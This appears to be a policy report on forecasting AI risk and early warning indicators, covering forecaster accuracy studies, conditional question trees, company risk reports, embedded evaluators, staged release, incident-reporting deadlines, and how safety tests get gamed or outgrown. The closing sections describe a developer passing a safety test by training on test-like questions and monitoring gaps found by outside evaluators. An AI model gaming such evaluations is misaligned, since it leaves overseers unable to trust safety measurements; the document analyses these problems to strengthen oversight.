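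A second study covered the effects of 13 possible American policies on COVID-19 deaths. In August 2020, two teams of forecasters with excellent records independently forecast these effects. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. Some later research supported their forecasts, for instance that banning large gatherings would have little effect, but other studies found that stay-at-home orders had weaker effects than the teams expected.

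The teams also forecast total deaths without any new policy, and these forecasts could be checked. For 2020, the median forecast was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Two independent teams can therefore agree closely and both be badly wrong. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, although the differences were small on average. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

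### Finding questions that resolve sooner

Forecasters can also look for nearer events that would change their minds about a distant one. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three skilled general forecasters. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria.

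Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their view of extinction if it did or didn't happen. A question is valuable if it is expected to change their view a lot. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1%. An event with a 10% chance would raise this to 5%, and its absence would lower it to about 0.56%. The average change is 0.8 percentage points. An event with a chance of one in a thousand that would raise the estimate to 50% produces an average change of only 0.1 points. (McCaslin and colleagues use a more complex formula, but it follows the same principle.)

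Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The difference was also large for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but it was not statistically significant. The most informative question, about whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, had only 6.3% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites.

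Some of the best indicators are themselves disasters, so they would arrive too late to prevent the first one. The superforecasters tended to prefer questions about such concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on what AI systems could do and whether developers could make them behave as intended. The reason for this difference is unclear, because the two groups were small and disagreed about the danger from the start.

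The test also relied on the superforecasters' predictions of how they would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest further research could check those predictions as questions begin to resolve in 2030. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus opened some of the questions to the public, including the one about 2100.

The interviews and question-writing took a lot of work, which AI could reduce. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But a safety regime most needs conditional questions, and AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts still considered AI systems weaker than top superforecasters on such questions.

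### What short-term questions showed about AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts and superforecasters who answer new questions every month. The outcomes of some questions are already known. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

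The test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the Institute's post, so this was a smaller leap than it seems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. If the 15 problems were a random sample of hard ones, a score of 5 would be consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The experts' forecast was still wrong, because it was about the test score and not the underlying ability.

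The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares 169 people's forecasts from 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

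Such errors are useful feedback because they run in the same direction. A forecaster who has twice underestimated progress has a reason to revise longer-term forecasts too. But treating short-term accuracy as an early indicator of long-term accuracy requires its own surrogacy assumption. Someone could predict test scores perfectly and still misjudge when, or whether, better scores lead to serious harm.

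Readers can also easily mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events, as one of the panel's questions showed. It gave three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists to predict how many of their colleagues would later choose each. The forum post *A major flaw* criticised the question for not including a "none of these" option. Other criticism led the Institute to correct its description of the result. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario, which isn't the same as a 23% chance that the scenario comes true.

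### Arrangements that shorten the wait in AI

AI companies and governments have introduced or promised several ways to get information sooner. Some mainly help people learn sooner what a company did, while others reveal certain kinds of harm earlier.

| Arrangement | Outcome lag | Compliance lag |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic risk reports | Unchanged, unless they include results from real use | Up to about six months, if readers trust the company |
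| Safety roadmap | Unchanged | Shorter for goals with a clear date |
| Embedded evaluators | Shorter for harms that leave traces in company records | Possibly days, if the evaluators may report freely |
| Staged release | Shorter for faults that appear quickly in use | Unchanged |
| Incident deadlines | Shorter after discovery, unchanged before it | Outsiders still need to know the date of discovery |

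When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it promised a risk report every three to six months. According to Williams and Freund, these reports cover all its public models and any internal models that it believes add significant risk. In them, the company assesses the overall danger and explains why it went ahead. If decisions are spread evenly over time, the public waits one and a half to three months on average for the next report. A company that releases a model every two months could make three releases between reports that are six months apart.

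Anthropic's safety roadmap lists goals for the coming months and years, and the company promises to say whether it has met them. This lets outsiders ask questions earlier, but Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress. Each year, a third party reviews whether the company has followed its main procedures. A risk report needs outside review only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text.

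Outside evaluators who work inside a company could check such claims continuously. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A pilot review by METR and Redwood Research exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which suggests what such evaluators could find. Evaluators with access to logs might have noticed the Medicare breach before OpenAI did, but they would be much less likely to notice a user who follows bad advice at home.

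Staged release gives a model to a small group first, which in theory lets a developer learn from real use before most people face the risk. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 5,000 users has a 61% chance of missing it. With 30,000 users, the chance falls to 5%. The trial must also last long enough for the fault to appear, and the first users should resemble the later ones, which is the comparability assumption again. A trial with expert companies could easily violate that assumption if the developer later releases the model to teenagers.

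The law sets deadlines for reporting certain serious incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and up to 15 for some other harms. As Williams and Freund note, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, and the EU code requires safety and security reports.

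In the Medicare case, OpenAI recorded the breach by 12 August and wrote to the Australian government on 10 September. A 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August, and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the roughly 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The laws that set these deadlines also require reports to their own authorities, not Australia's. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so this breach probably wouldn't have qualified.

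A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could discourage it from looking. A developer that reviews old records, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the Hugging Face attack, finds more incidents to report than one that leaves them unread. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring regular searches as well as prompt reports.

### Indicators that people game or outgrow

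An indicator can stop predicting the later result once people gain from improving it. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertisements. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A company that then rewards its staff for clicks may get misleading advertisements that attract clicks but no buyers. Also measuring how long people spend on the website would expose some of these advertisements. Teachers can similarly raise test scores by preparing pupils for the test and little else.

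AI developers face the same temptation. Suppose a regulator allows a model on the market only if it scores at least 80 on a safety test, and a developer's model scores 60. Each extra point costs $1 million through real safety work or $200,000 through training on questions like those in the test. The developer can pass for $4 million instead of $20 million, without making the model any safer. The regulator could add a secret test, but training on the known questions may raise the score on that test too. In this example, real safety work is the cheaper way to pass the secret test only if less than a fifth of the improvement from that training carries over.

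Companies can also influence an indicator by deciding how to interpret it. Anthropic had reason to do this while an ambiguous test result could trigger a pause.

Even an honestly run test stops being useful when models outgrow it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours. The test can't reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 60, so a developer that promised to add safeguards at 40 hours couldn't be sure when a model had reached that threshold.

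Forecasts about such a test also lose their value once scores pass the range that its tasks can measure, because nobody can then tell precisely how accurate the forecasts were. One example is the question about near-term progress on METR's time horizon in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

METR can extend the range with longer tasks, but it has to find out how long skilled people take to complete them. For a task that takes a person a month, that step alone takes at least a month. The early indicator therefore takes longer to prepare as models improve, and developers may release several more models in the meantime.
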